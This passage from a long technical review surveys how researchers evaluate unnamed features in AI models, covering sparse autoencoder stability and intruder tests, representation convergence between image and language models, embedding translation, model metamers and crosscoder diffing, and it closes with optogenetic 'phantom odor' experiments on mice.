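Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features from a small language model and were right 65% of the time, or 78% when the passages activated the feature most strongly. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Scores from the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet were generally lower than theirs, but the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.85 across features.

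In another version of the test, all five passages activated the feature, but one, the intruder, did so at a different strength. If features were only on or off, the judge would have to guess and would be right one time in five. Another language model, acting as judge, found the intruder 51% of the time when the intruder was the weakest example and the other four were among the strongest, so for some features the meaning changes with the strength of activation.

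A high score shows that the judge noticed a shared pattern, but not which one. A low score is harder to interpret, because there may be a pattern that the judge can't see. This is a serious limitation for features that represent concepts nobody has.

### Cross-seed stability

Cross-seed stability is the degree to which a feature reappears when the SAE is retrained from a different random start. Measuring it requires no judge. The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so researchers first have to match the features of the two dictionaries. For every possible pair, they calculate the cosine of the angle between the two features' directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. A standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn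 Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) do this once with the encoder's directions and once with the decoder's. They call a feature shared if it has the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

By this rule, two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Two SAEs with 32,000 features each, trained on a smaller model, shared 42%. Even among nine SAEs trained on that smaller model, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Some of the unmatched features had good descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87, but its cosine similarity with its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10.

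An unmatched feature may also be part of something that does reappear. Suppose one SAE learns three features with the directions

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

and another learns

(⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔)

The highest cosine similarity between any feature in the first set and any in the second is 0.67, so none of them counts as shared. But both sets span the same three-dimensional space, which the two SAEs divide differently.

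Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied 96 SAEs trained on the language model GPT-2 and found that most features reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none. The unstable features occupied much the same region of GPT-2's activity each time, even though their individual directions changed. They often responded to surface patterns such as fragments of words. Removing them damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features.

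The most important features can be an exception. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much worse the model's predictions became without them. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with roughly half of features chosen at random. The cause is a few extremely large values in the model's activity, which put most of its variation along a single direction. Each SAE builds that direction out of different features. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features in the affected models had a match in another run. The problem is confined to the very top of the ranking. Across all features, the more important ones were slightly more stable, which is consistent with Gerasimov and colleagues.

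Stability also depends on the SAE's settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable when the SAE kept 64 active per input, 56% when it kept 128, and almost none when it kept 256. Statistics from a single SAE, including how crowded a feature's neighborhood in the dictionary is, ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time. Researchers may therefore be able to estimate stability without training several SAEs.

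### Screening features in Boltz-1

Jedryszek and Crook (2026) combined the two tests in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*. They studied an SAE with 2,048 features from a middle layer of Boltz-1, an open-source model that predicts protein structures. Testing every feature with a language model is expensive, so they wanted to know whether they could use stability to choose which features to test.

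They sampled 150 features that are active fairly rarely, and 141 of these met basic requirements, such as being active in enough proteins. For each feature, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to pick the intruder from five stretches of protein, each 33 residues long. A feature passed if Claude was right at least half the time. Seventeen of the 141 passed, or one for every 8.3 tested.

Jedryszek and Crook then measured each feature's stability as its average cosine with its partners in two other SAEs. Seventeen features had a stability of at least 0.5, and nine of those had passed the test. Testing only the stable features would have taken 1.9 tests for each passing feature found, a 4.4-fold reduction, but would have missed the other eight that had passed.

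With so few features, the saving is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval is 2.2 to 8.5). The researchers also chose this range of activity after an earlier comparison, mostly of more active features, found no benefit from stability. The saving leaves out the cost of training the extra SAEs. Judging all 141 features cost $28.76, probably less than two more training runs would. Using stability would save money only with a much larger set of features, or where the extra SAEs already exist.

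Small details of the test had large effects. The judge scored 17% on features known to detect a single amino acid when it could write only 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 97% when it could write 512. Without those known cases, the researchers could easily have concluded that the features were incoherent. The highlighting could also reveal the intruder. If the intruder's highlights were in random positions, a program that saw only the positions could identify it 80% of the time. Jedryszek and Crook therefore copied the intruder's highlights from real examples, and the program then did no better than chance.

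### What the judge was responding to

A simpler measure, residue precision, ranked the features better than stability did. It is the share of a feature's active residues that are the most common amino acid among them. If a feature is active on 100 residues and 84 of them are cysteine, its residue precision is 0.84. Ranking the 141 features by residue precision gave an average precision of 0.77, compared with 0.40 for stability. Testing only the 25 features with a residue precision of at least 0.5 would have found 14 of the 17 that passed. The measure also requires only one SAE. Jedryszek and Crook thought of it after looking at the same data, so it needs testing on new features.

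The test probably works because the judge mostly noticed amino acids. The researchers wrote a rule, based only on which amino acids are highlighted, that picks the stretch whose mix differs most from the others. Over 5,640 trials, the rule was right 36.3% of the time and the judge 34.3%. Sixteen of the 17 features that passed with the judge also passed with the rule. In the 150 trials where the most common highlighted amino acid was the same in the intruder as in the other stretches, the judge was right 15% of the time, no better than guessing.

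The judge can bring human categories into the intruder test even though the test requires no labels. Here the instructions encouraged this by telling the judge to start with the simplest explanation, the identity of the amino acid. The judge also saw each protein's name and nearby database annotations. A feature that tracks one amino acid is coherent, so the judge was right to pass those features. But an equally coherent feature could fail because the judge doesn't think to look for its pattern.

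Jedryszek and Crook recommend using intruders with the same highlighted amino acids as the real examples. The judge would then have to look for something else, though it might turn to the next most familiar category.

### The features that stability discarded

Some of the most interesting features fell below the stability threshold. Four of them detect residues that hold a zinc atom. A fifth detects the histidine in the HRD motif, a sequence of three amino acids at the active site of many kinases (enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules). Their stability ranged from 0.21 to 0.41. Four of the five had passed the intruder test, and the other, a zinc feature, had narrowly failed.

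The researchers separately tested whether these features are meaningful by turning a language model's description of each one into a prediction about known proteins. A feature that only detects cysteine would often be active at zinc sites, because cysteines often hold zinc, so the researchers compared the residues that activated the zinc features with histidines and cysteines in general. The activating residues were 6 to 13 times as likely to be at a zinc site. Histidines that activated the HRD feature were 114 times as likely as other histidines to be in the motif, and the feature was active at nine of the 23 motifs in the data.

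For the 17 features that passed, every claim about amino acids held up, as did 11 of the 16 testable claims about context. The model that wrote the descriptions had seen some database annotations, but leaving out the proteins it had seen changed none of these results.

Selecting for stability kept six of the seven features that respond to an amino acid almost wherever it occurs, but only three of the ten that respond to an amino acid in particular contexts. Jedryszek and Crook checked whether the zinc and HRD features might be reappearing as differently divided regions, as in the three-dimensional example. They found no sign of it, although they had only five features and tried only one way of grouping them. Low stability is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a feature. Finding out whether Boltz-1 uses these features would require changing them and observing the effect.

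### No canonical dictionary

If SAEs recovered the basic units of a model's representation, a larger dictionary should add missing units and leave the existing ones unchanged. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this on two language models, mainly GPT-2, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones).

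To test whether a smaller SAE's features were complete, researchers moved features into it from a larger one. Some made the smaller SAE's copy of GPT-2's activity more accurate, so they carried information it had missed. For example, an SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and an SAE with 768 features had nothing similar. Other features made the copy less accurate because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already had. The researchers could instead use these to replace the corresponding features in the smaller SAE.

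The larger dictionaries also contained features that combine simpler ones. If a model represents three colors and three shapes, a small SAE might learn one feature for each, so a blue square activates two of the six. A larger SAE can learn nine features, one for each combination of color and shape, and a blue square then activates only one. Training rewards sparsity, so it favors a "blue square" feature over separate "blue" and "square" features, even though the combined feature adds no information.

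Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into features for science, famous people, Germany and words that start with "E", among others. The second SAE had 2,304 features, which accounted for 55% of the variance in the decoder directions of the first SAE's 49,152 features. Some features with no obvious name may therefore be combinations of parts that have names, although the remaining 45% of the variance could include unnamed parts.

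They recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. Their results show that making SAEs larger is unlikely to find canonical units, though such units may still exist. This is compatible with the identifiability theorems described earlier, which apply to ideal sparse coding under conditions that a trained SAE may not meet.

### Whether a feature is active when it should be

The intruder test mostly uses inputs that activate a feature, so it can't show whether the feature misses similar inputs. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tests for this. The researchers give a language model 15 passages that activate a feature, but no description of the feature, and ask it to write ten more like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

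They applied this to an SAE with a million features trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 features with excellent scores for their descriptions, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. A feature that seems to detect harmful requests might therefore miss many of them. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries, falling from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. One known cause is that a specific feature can activate in place of a general one, as in the earlier elephant example.

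The new passages might have been poor imitations, so people compared 62 that did not activate a feature with original passages that did. They rated 79% of the 62 indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine examples.

That check covered only features that already had good descriptions. If a language model can't identify what 15 passages have in common, its imitations will lack that shared property, and the feature will seem insensitive even if it isn't. Tian and colleagues also had to exclude 79% of the features in the million-feature SAEs because they were too rare or stopped responding when the passages were shortened. Rare features and those that depend on long contexts could plausibly represent concepts without names.

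### How much remains unexplained

An SAE misses part of a model's activity altogether, and some of the activity it does reproduce comes from features that nobody has interpreted. The standard measure of the first gap is

unexplained share = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²

where x is the model's activity, x̂ is the SAE's copy and x̄ is the average activity. For the language model Qwen 2.5 7B, Delisle and Tan got 0.04%, which suggests that almost nothing is missing. But nearly all of the variance lies along the one direction that the enormous values create. Suppose the total variance is 1,000 units, of which 999 lie along that direction. An SAE that copies the direction perfectly but misses a third of the remaining unit leaves only 0.03% unexplained. When Delisle and Tan excluded the direction, the unexplained share for Qwen rose to 33%. Across the models they tested, it was between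 12% and 33%.

Some of this gap depends on the training data. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), SAEs trained on text from a single domain explained about 15–20% more of the variance than general-purpose ones.

An SAE can reproduce much more of a model's activity than people have interpreted. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examines a task in which a language model has to complete a sentence with the right name. The SAE explained 99.7% of the variance in the model's activity at the end of the sentence, but the fifteen interpreted features explained only 30.7%. The other features might also be about names or might do something else.

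A high share of explained variance doesn't mean that the features are real, either. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* reports that SAEs explained about as much of the variance in an untrained language model as in a trained one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a test on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions. Two types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the directions. Another type recovered nearly all of them, so SAEs don't always fail this way, but a researcher who doesn't know the true directions can't rely on explained variance to detect the failure.

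The figure of one in seven features scoring below 30% on the intruder test comes from a sample of 56 and counts every feature equally. Counting them equally makes a dictionary look better understood than it is. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of SAEs and found that the features that contribute most to the total activation are less interpretable than the rest and more often near-duplicates. In a typical SAE, the ten most frequently active features accounted for 7.8% of the activation on an input, and in some SAEs for over 30%.

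Other scores are no more reliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compared four variants of one SAE design on 34 measures. On 27 of them, less than a fifth of the variation in scores came from differences between the variants. The rest came from random starts and from when in training the researchers measured. For image models, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that standard measures of interpretability did not correlate with one another.

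### Discovering concepts and acting on them

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs can be valuable despite such problems if researchers use them to discover concepts rather than to act on concepts they already have. They review the 113 classification tasks mentioned earlier and a benchmark of 500 concepts in which four other methods, including simply asking a language model, detected concepts better than an SAE. They note that an SAE's copy can't contain more information than the original activity, so it starts at a disadvantage when the concept is known. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority.

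The positive evidence comes from tasks where the goal is to find out which concept is involved. In one, researchers studying what makes people click on headlines trained an SAE on representations of the headlines, picked the features that predicted clicks, and had a language model name them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than other methods did, and raters found them more helpful. In another, researchers studied a language model writing a rhyming couplet. A feature for "rabbit" was active as soon as the model finished the first line. This suggested that the model had chosen the rhyme before starting the second line, and further experiments confirmed it.

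*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests the claim more directly. It trains SAEs on an image model without labels, then checks whether single features match categories such as "person" and "toilet". The features matched these categories better than older methods such as clustering did. This is good evidence that SAEs can find concepts without labels, but the test can count only concepts that people have already labeled.

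Peng and colleagues acknowledge two possible objections. One is that even if the distinction holds, the most important problems, such as steering a model, involve known concepts. The other is that the distinction is too sharp, because SAEs are also getting better at tasks involving known concepts. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* raises a difficulty for discovery itself. Nothing in an SAE's training limits how similar two features can be, so several features may have sensible descriptions without any clear difference between them.

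The case for using features to discover concepts is weakest when a feature has no name. Peng and colleagues argue that an unreliable feature does little harm, because once it has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for that concept directly and stop using the feature. A feature for surprise that misses half the surprising headlines can still lead to a correct finding about surprise. But researchers can't label headlines for a concept they can't describe. They would have to keep using the feature, and any inputs it misses would affect their conclusions.

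## Comparing AI models with one another without naming their features

A feature that nobody can name may have a counterpart in another model, which researchers can look for by comparing the two models directly. Smell researchers compare brains by the distances between odors, use metamers to find which differences a perceiver misses, and follow a single brain as its code changes. AI researchers have tried all three methods on neural networks, whose activity they can record in full.

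### The claim that models converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. Pictures and text record the same world, and the more tasks a model must perform, the fewer representations will work for all of them. Larger, more general models should therefore develop similar representations.

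The main measure compares models without naming their features. It uses 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, one list contains the ten nearest pictures in an image model's representation. A second list contains the ten captions nearest to that picture's caption in a language model's representation. The score is the share of neighbors that the two lists have in common, averaged over all pairs.

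Better language models agreed more with image models, but the score reached only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbors out of ten on average. Guessing would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means weak agreement or strong agreement plus noise. As counterexamples, they noted that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech" and that a model built for one narrow task may rely on shortcuts that no other model shares.

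### Why larger models can look more alike

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two statistical reasons for larger models to score higher. First, measures that compare whole geometries give positive scores even to unrelated representations when the representations have many dimensions and the sample of inputs is small. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two 40-layer models have 1,600.

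To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, then repeated the whole analysis, including the choice of layers. They did this many times and took as a threshold c the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceeded:

calibrated score = (score − c) / (1 − c), or 0 if the score is below c

The correction turns a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.35 into 0.08. In 204 pairs of image and language models, one popular measure of whole geometries correlated at 0.86 with the language model's ability before the correction and at 0.45 after it. The correlation for shared neighbors stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbors, but not on the distances between them.

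You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, objected that this comparison changes two things at once. The neighbor measure is local and ignores distances, while the other measures are global and use them. They built a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they joined all the inputs into one tree using the shortest links that do not form a loop, then counted the links shared by two models' trees. Agreement on these links also rose with ability after calibration.

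They then gave each shared link less credit the more its length differed between models A and B:

credit = exp(−|log(dᴬ / dᴮ)| / t)

Agreement weakened and the trend flattened as t got smaller. But the test is very strict when t is small. A 10% difference in length gets a credit of 0.91 when t is 1, and less than 0.0001 when t is 0.01. The result rules out a close match between distances, but the distances could still be roughly similar.

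### How fine the agreement is

The ten nearest neighbors among 1,024 pictures are the closest 1%, and some of them are only loosely related. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, which made the ten nearest much closer matches. The score for an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. An image model might put a car next to others in the same pose, while a language model puts its caption next to captions about the same make. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models still agreed strongly in the larger collections, so a large collection does not by itself prevent agreement. When the researchers counted the nearest 1% instead of the nearest ten, the score for image and language models stayed stable as the collection grew.

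When Koepke and colleagues measured ability by reasoning tests, they also found that recent language models did not continue the original trend. Longer captions improved agreement, but only up to 100–250 words. The RSA score between image and language models was 0.75 using only the three main directions of each representation and 0.55 using all directions.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language models share coarse structure but arrange the details differently. One of their results fits this conclusion poorly. Within single categories, such as one breed of dog, agreement between image and language models was 77–85% of the agreement between image models, compared with only 51–58% across all the pictures.

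Part of the dispute is about what counts as the same representation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that almost any two representations can match on a small sample if any linear mapping is allowed, while representations from models of different designs generally don't match if their distances must be identical. The evidence suggests that an unnamed feature is likely to have a counterpart in other models if it marks a broad division of the inputs. A feature that marks a fine distinction may not have one, especially in a model trained on another kind of data.

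### Matching colors without knowing which is which

All these comparisons start from inputs that the researchers have already matched. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) tried to recover the matches from distances alone. Their distances were ratings of how different two colors look, for pairs drawn from a set of 93. The ratings came from 426 people with typical color vision and from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which received the colors as web color codes.

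The method looks for the matching that makes the two tables of distances agree best. Suppose people rate red and orange 1 unit apart, red and blue 5, and orange and blue 6. A model has three unlabeled colors, x, y and z, with distances of 1 between y and z, 5 between x and z, and 6 between x and y. Matching x to blue, y to orange and z to red makes every distance agree. Swapping red and orange leaves two distances off by 1 unit each.

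With 93 colors there are far too many matchings to try, so the algorithm works with probabilities. Let Γᵢₖ be the weight it gives to matching the people's color i with the model's color k. It adjusts these weights to minimize

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

where D and D′ are the two tables and the sum runs over every pair of colors in each. The search can get stuck in a poor solution. Kawakita and colleagues therefore ran it 500 times from random starting points, with different amounts of smoothing, and kept the solution with the lowest total. They used the color labels only afterwards, to count correct matches.

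| Compared with people with typical color vision | RSA | Colors matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB (a standard color space) | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB (amounts of red, green and blue) | 0.60 | 5.4% |

Random guessing would match 1.1% of the colors correctly. LAB has nearly the same RSA score as GPT-4 but almost no correct matches, so a high correlation between distances doesn't guarantee that anyone could identify individual items from them. A low matching rate is harder to interpret. GPT-3.5's wrong matches were mostly to similar colors, but these count as complete failures. An arrangement with near symmetries could also have a low rate despite being almost right, as the theory of unlabeled codes predicts.

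The method also failed between people with typical color vision and 257 people with red–green color blindness, matching only 7.5% of the colors. It can therefore detect a difference in perception without anyone describing a color. But the method compared group averages, and the GPT results come from the models' answers. Kawakita and colleagues could not examine GPT-4's internal activity, so whether its representation of color resembles ours remains unknown.

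### Translating between models without paired texts

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces for a whole text, and search engines use embeddings to find similar documents. Different models give the same text unrelated numbers. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a translator that learns to turn one model's embeddings into another's without seeing any text that both models have embedded.

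They took a million embeddings from each model, all of different texts. Small networks carry each model's embeddings into a shared space and out again. Training imposes four requirements:

- An embedding that enters the shared space and returns to its own model should come back unchanged.
- An embedding translated into the other model's space and back should also come back unchanged.
- Translation should preserve how similar embeddings are to one another.
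- A second network, trained to tell translated embeddings from real ones, should fail. The same applies inside the shared space.

The first two requirements alone allow many wrong translations, because any reversible scrambling satisfies them. For one pair of models, accuracy fell from 91% to zero when Jha and colleagues dropped either the second requirement, the third, or the part of the fourth that covers the shared space.

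Vec2vec was tested by translating a text's embedding from one model to another and checking whether the nearest of 8,192 real embeddings in the second model belonged to the same text. Between text models built on different base networks, the match was correct 82–100% of the time. Several methods that match points directly, including Gromov–Wasserstein, got almost none right, even though they had the advantage of using embeddings of the same texts. Vec2vec's perfect scores between models built on the same base network mean less, because those models were already so similar that untranslated embeddings gave the right match at least 99% of the time.

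Translation to or from CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, was between 0% and 72% accurate. This fits Koepke and colleagues' finding that agreement is weaker across kinds of data. When translators trained on Wikipedia text were used on medical records, their accuracy was 1–60% between models with different base networks. With 10,000 embeddings from one of the models instead of a million, accuracy was 1%, but with 50,000 it was 81%.

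Training was also unreliable. When Jha and colleagues trained translators between unrelated models from 15 random starts, only three reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed. They reported the best of several runs. Someone with no paired texts could not measure a run's accuracy, so they would need another way to recognize a good one.

A successful translation makes an unknown model's embeddings readable with tools built for a known one. Jha and colleagues translated embeddings of company emails and recovered some information about up to 80% of the emails, as judged by a language model. This is a privacy risk, but it also shows how researchers could apply feature names from a well-studied model to an unfamiliar one. If a feature has no name in either model, translation can only show where its counterpart is.

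### Inputs that a network treats as equal

Odor metamers are mixtures that people cannot tell apart. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks that recognize images or speech. Their method works because each stage of a network can discard information. If a stage has one unit that adds two pixel values, the inputs (3, 1) and (0, 4) both produce 4, and no later stage can distinguish them.

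To make a metamer of a photograph x, the researchers recorded the activity f(x) that it produced at one stage. They started from random noise z and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to reduce

‖f(z) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

while leaving the network's weights alone. They accepted the result only if its activity matched the photograph's far better than two random photographs match each other, and if the network put both in the same category. People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories.

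Metamers from early stages looked much like the originals. Those from the last stages often looked like noise, and people classified them little better than chance, although the networks classified them as reliably as real photographs. This happened in all ten standard image networks in the main experiments, and speech networks gave similar results. Networks trained without category labels had the same problem. Two of the image networks ranked highest on a benchmark for predicting brain responses, so a model can predict responses to ordinary images well and still be insensitive to differences that matter to people.

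Training a network on images altered to fool it made its metamers easier to recognize, but they were still harder to recognize than natural images. Resistance to such altered images did not explain the improvement, because among networks trained this way, the more resistant ones did not have metamers that were significantly easier to recognize.

Feather and colleagues also found that people tended to recognize a network's metamers when other networks did too. This suggests that each network is insensitive to some differences that other networks detect, beyond those its task allows it to ignore. A follow-up, *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), made metamers for several networks at once by switching between them every few steps. These could look natural and recognizable even when they matched late stages, unlike metamers for single networks.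 *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the method to graph networks, the type used to make the principal odor map. The two mirror-image forms of carvone are metamers for that map, though most people can smell the difference.

Researchers can use metamers to find what a network discards without naming what it represents. In the human test, however, people chose among named categories, such as types of object. A same-or-different test would avoid this, but Feather and colleagues considered it too strict, since a network trained for one task need not keep every detail that people notice.

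### Finding what fine-tuning added

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a model to a purpose, such as conversation. Like drift in the piriform cortex, it changes how the same system responds to the same inputs. These changes are hard to find by comparing the features of an SAE trained before fine-tuning with those of one trained after it, because even two SAEs trained on exactly the same model can share as few as 30% of their features. Most of the features without a match might therefore have nothing to do with fine-tuning.

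A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for both models. It reads the activity of the base model A and the fine-tuned model B on the same text, computes a single list of feature strengths, and rebuilds both activities from it:

Shared strengths: f = ReLU(Wᴬxᴬ + Wᴮxᴮ + c)

Copies: x̂ᴬ = Dᴬf + bᴬ and x̂ᴮ = Dᴮf + bᴮ

Each feature has one strength but a separate direction in each model. If a feature helps rebuild only model B's activity, training should shrink its direction in model A to zero. Researchers can therefore look for new features by comparing the lengths of each feature's two directions, without describing any of the features.

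The original loss penalizes each feature's strength multiplied by the total length of its directions, and this penalty creates false differences. Suppose a feature has strength 1, and the ideal length of its direction is 1 in B and 0.1 in A. With a penalty weight of 0.3, training chooses each length a to minimize

(ideal length − a)² + 0.3a

The best length is 0.85 in B and exactly 0 in A, so the feature looks new although the base model had a weak version of it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) calls this complete shrinkage. In a second artifact, latent decoupling, the base model has the same information but the crosscoder assigns it to other features. Most of the features that seemed to exist only in the chat model had one of these problems, and relatively few of them were interpretable.

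*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* proposes BatchTopK as a possible remedy for both artifacts. BatchTopK removes the length penalty and keeps only the strongest features across a batch of inputs. This limit on the number of features discourages the crosscoder from splitting one piece of information between two of them.

Narrow fine-tuning, which teaches a model one specific thing, may change so little of the model's activity that a crosscoder can rebuild nearly all of it without representing the change. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) introduces a variant for such cases. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares models from different developers, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using 100 million matched pairs of activity from their middle layers. It also tests a version designed to separate out features found in only one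 model.

### An unnamed difference in an audit

Researchers still tend to use feature names to decide which differences between models to investigate. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* reports causal tests of features whose descriptions suggested a difference in behavior. A feature without a convincing description would not have qualified for testing, even if its effect was large.

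An auditor could choose features by other criteria. To rule out an artifact, the auditor would first retrain the crosscoder and check whether a simple classifier can predict the feature's strength from the base model's activity. If it can, the base model already had the information, and fine-tuning may have changed only how the model uses it. The auditor can then run both models on the inputs that activate the feature most. If their outputs differ much more on these inputs than on inputs where the feature is inactive, the feature deserves attention, and people can judge whether the outputs are harmful. Comparing versions saved during fine-tuning could show when the feature appeared and which training examples activate it.

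None of this shows whether the developers intended the change. Fine-tuning is supposed to alter a model, so most real differences will be harmless or desirable. Without a description of the feature, it is also hard to guess which untested inputs would activate it, so harmless outputs in the tests are weak reassurance. The auditor can monitor the feature while the model is in use and send the inputs that activate it to a person for review.

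### How models differ from brains as objects of study

In most respects, a model is easier to study than a brain. Neuroscientists record a few hundred or a few thousand neurons and have to allow for changes in sniffing, attention and electrode position. In an open model, researchers can record every unit, repeat an input exactly and read every weight. Measurement noise therefore does not explain why two models respond differently to an input, though the choice of inputs and the randomness of training may.

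Agreement is harder to interpret. Different mice can have similar odor geometries because they have similar receptors and experiences. Two language models may have similar geometries because they were trained on much the same internet text, just as the odor maps agreed partly because they shared databases. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar structure also doesn't establish what either model represents, and calls for evidence about how the models use their representations in tasks.

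For smell, mice or people can independently check a geometry. Researchers can ask a language model for similarity ratings, as Kawakita and colleagues did, but the answers come from the network whose geometry is being checked. Feather and colleagues could use people as independent judges because people can recognize objects and speech. People cannot judge a concept that the model has but they lack. Other networks might be able to, but only if they have learned the concept too.

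## Interventions: changing part of an unlabeled code and observing the effect

Most of the evidence so far is correlational. It shows that a feature is active when certain inputs are present, or that the feature has a counterpart in another system. Even a strong correlation does not show that the system uses the feature.

### Information that a system carries but does not use

Suppose a network has two features, f₁ and f₂, and both equal 1 for every lemon odor and 0 for every other odor. The network's output is

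y = 2f₁ + 0f₂

Both features correlate perfectly with lemon and with the output, so a probe could read lemon from either. But if an experimenter sets f₁ to 0 while the network processes a lemon odor, the output falls from 2 to 0, whereas setting f₂ to 0 does not change the output. Similarly, *Structure, Not Sequence* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model may not use the features of a real SAE, even if the SAE copies the model's activity accurately and its features are highly selective.

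An intervention sets a feature to a value v that the experimenter chooses and compares the results:

effect of f = average output with f set to v − average output with f left alone

An experimenter who records a feature's effects on many outputs can define the feature by those effects. For example, "the feature that raises output 20 and lowers outputs 3 and 8" identifies one feature without describing what it represents.

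Pashkovski and colleagues silenced neurons in the piriform cortex, which is also an intervention, but it affects a whole population of neurons at once. To learn what one part of an odor's pattern contributes, researchers have to change only that part.

### Artificial odors made of light

In 2020 Edmund Chong, Dmitry Rinberg and colleagues solved this problem by creating the whole pattern themselves. They bypassed the nose by projecting spots of light onto the olfactory bulbs of mice that had a light-sensitive protein in their olfactory neurons. Each artificial odor consisted of six randomly placed spots that lit up in sequence over about a third of a second, according to Scientific American's *Cracking the Neural Code with Phantom Smells*. Each spot covered one to three glomeruli, Science News reports in *How to make a mouse smell a smell that doesn’t actually exist*.

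Chong (2020) describes the training in *Synthetic odors created by activating brain cells help neuroscientists understand how smell works*. Over several weeks, each mouse learned to lick for water when its own target pattern appeared and to ignore other random patterns. The mice learned to tell artificial odors apart about as quickly as real ones. The researchers had adjusted the patterns to broadly resemble real activity in the bulb, but nobody knows what the patterns smelled like to the mice or whether they match any real odor.

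The researchers then altered the target by replacing spots, swapping their order or delaying them, and measured how much less reliably the mouse recognized the altered version. Changes to the first glomeruli in the sequence reduced accuracy by as much as 30%, while changes to the last reduced it by as little as 5%, according to NYU Langone, where the team worked. Delays also reduced accuracy more near the beginning than near the end.

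The effects of several changes added up. The team could therefore predict a mouse's response to any scrambled version of the target with a linear model, which has roughly this form:

loss of recognition ≈ w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₆c₆

Here cᵢ is the size of the change to spot i and wᵢ is the weight of that spot. If changing the first spot reduces recognition by 30% and changing the last reduces it by 5%, changing both should reduce it by about 35%. If the code worked like a bar code, changing a single spot would make the pattern as unfamiliar as an entirely new one.

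The experiment needed no odor descriptor. The researchers chose the target pattern, used water rewards to train the mouse to report it, and used the mouse's licking to measure how readily it mistook an altered pattern for the original. The weights measure how much each spot contributes to recognition, which a list of adjectives could not do. But they apply only to one learned target, and the same spot might matter more or less in another odor. Real odors also activate far more of the bulb than six spots.

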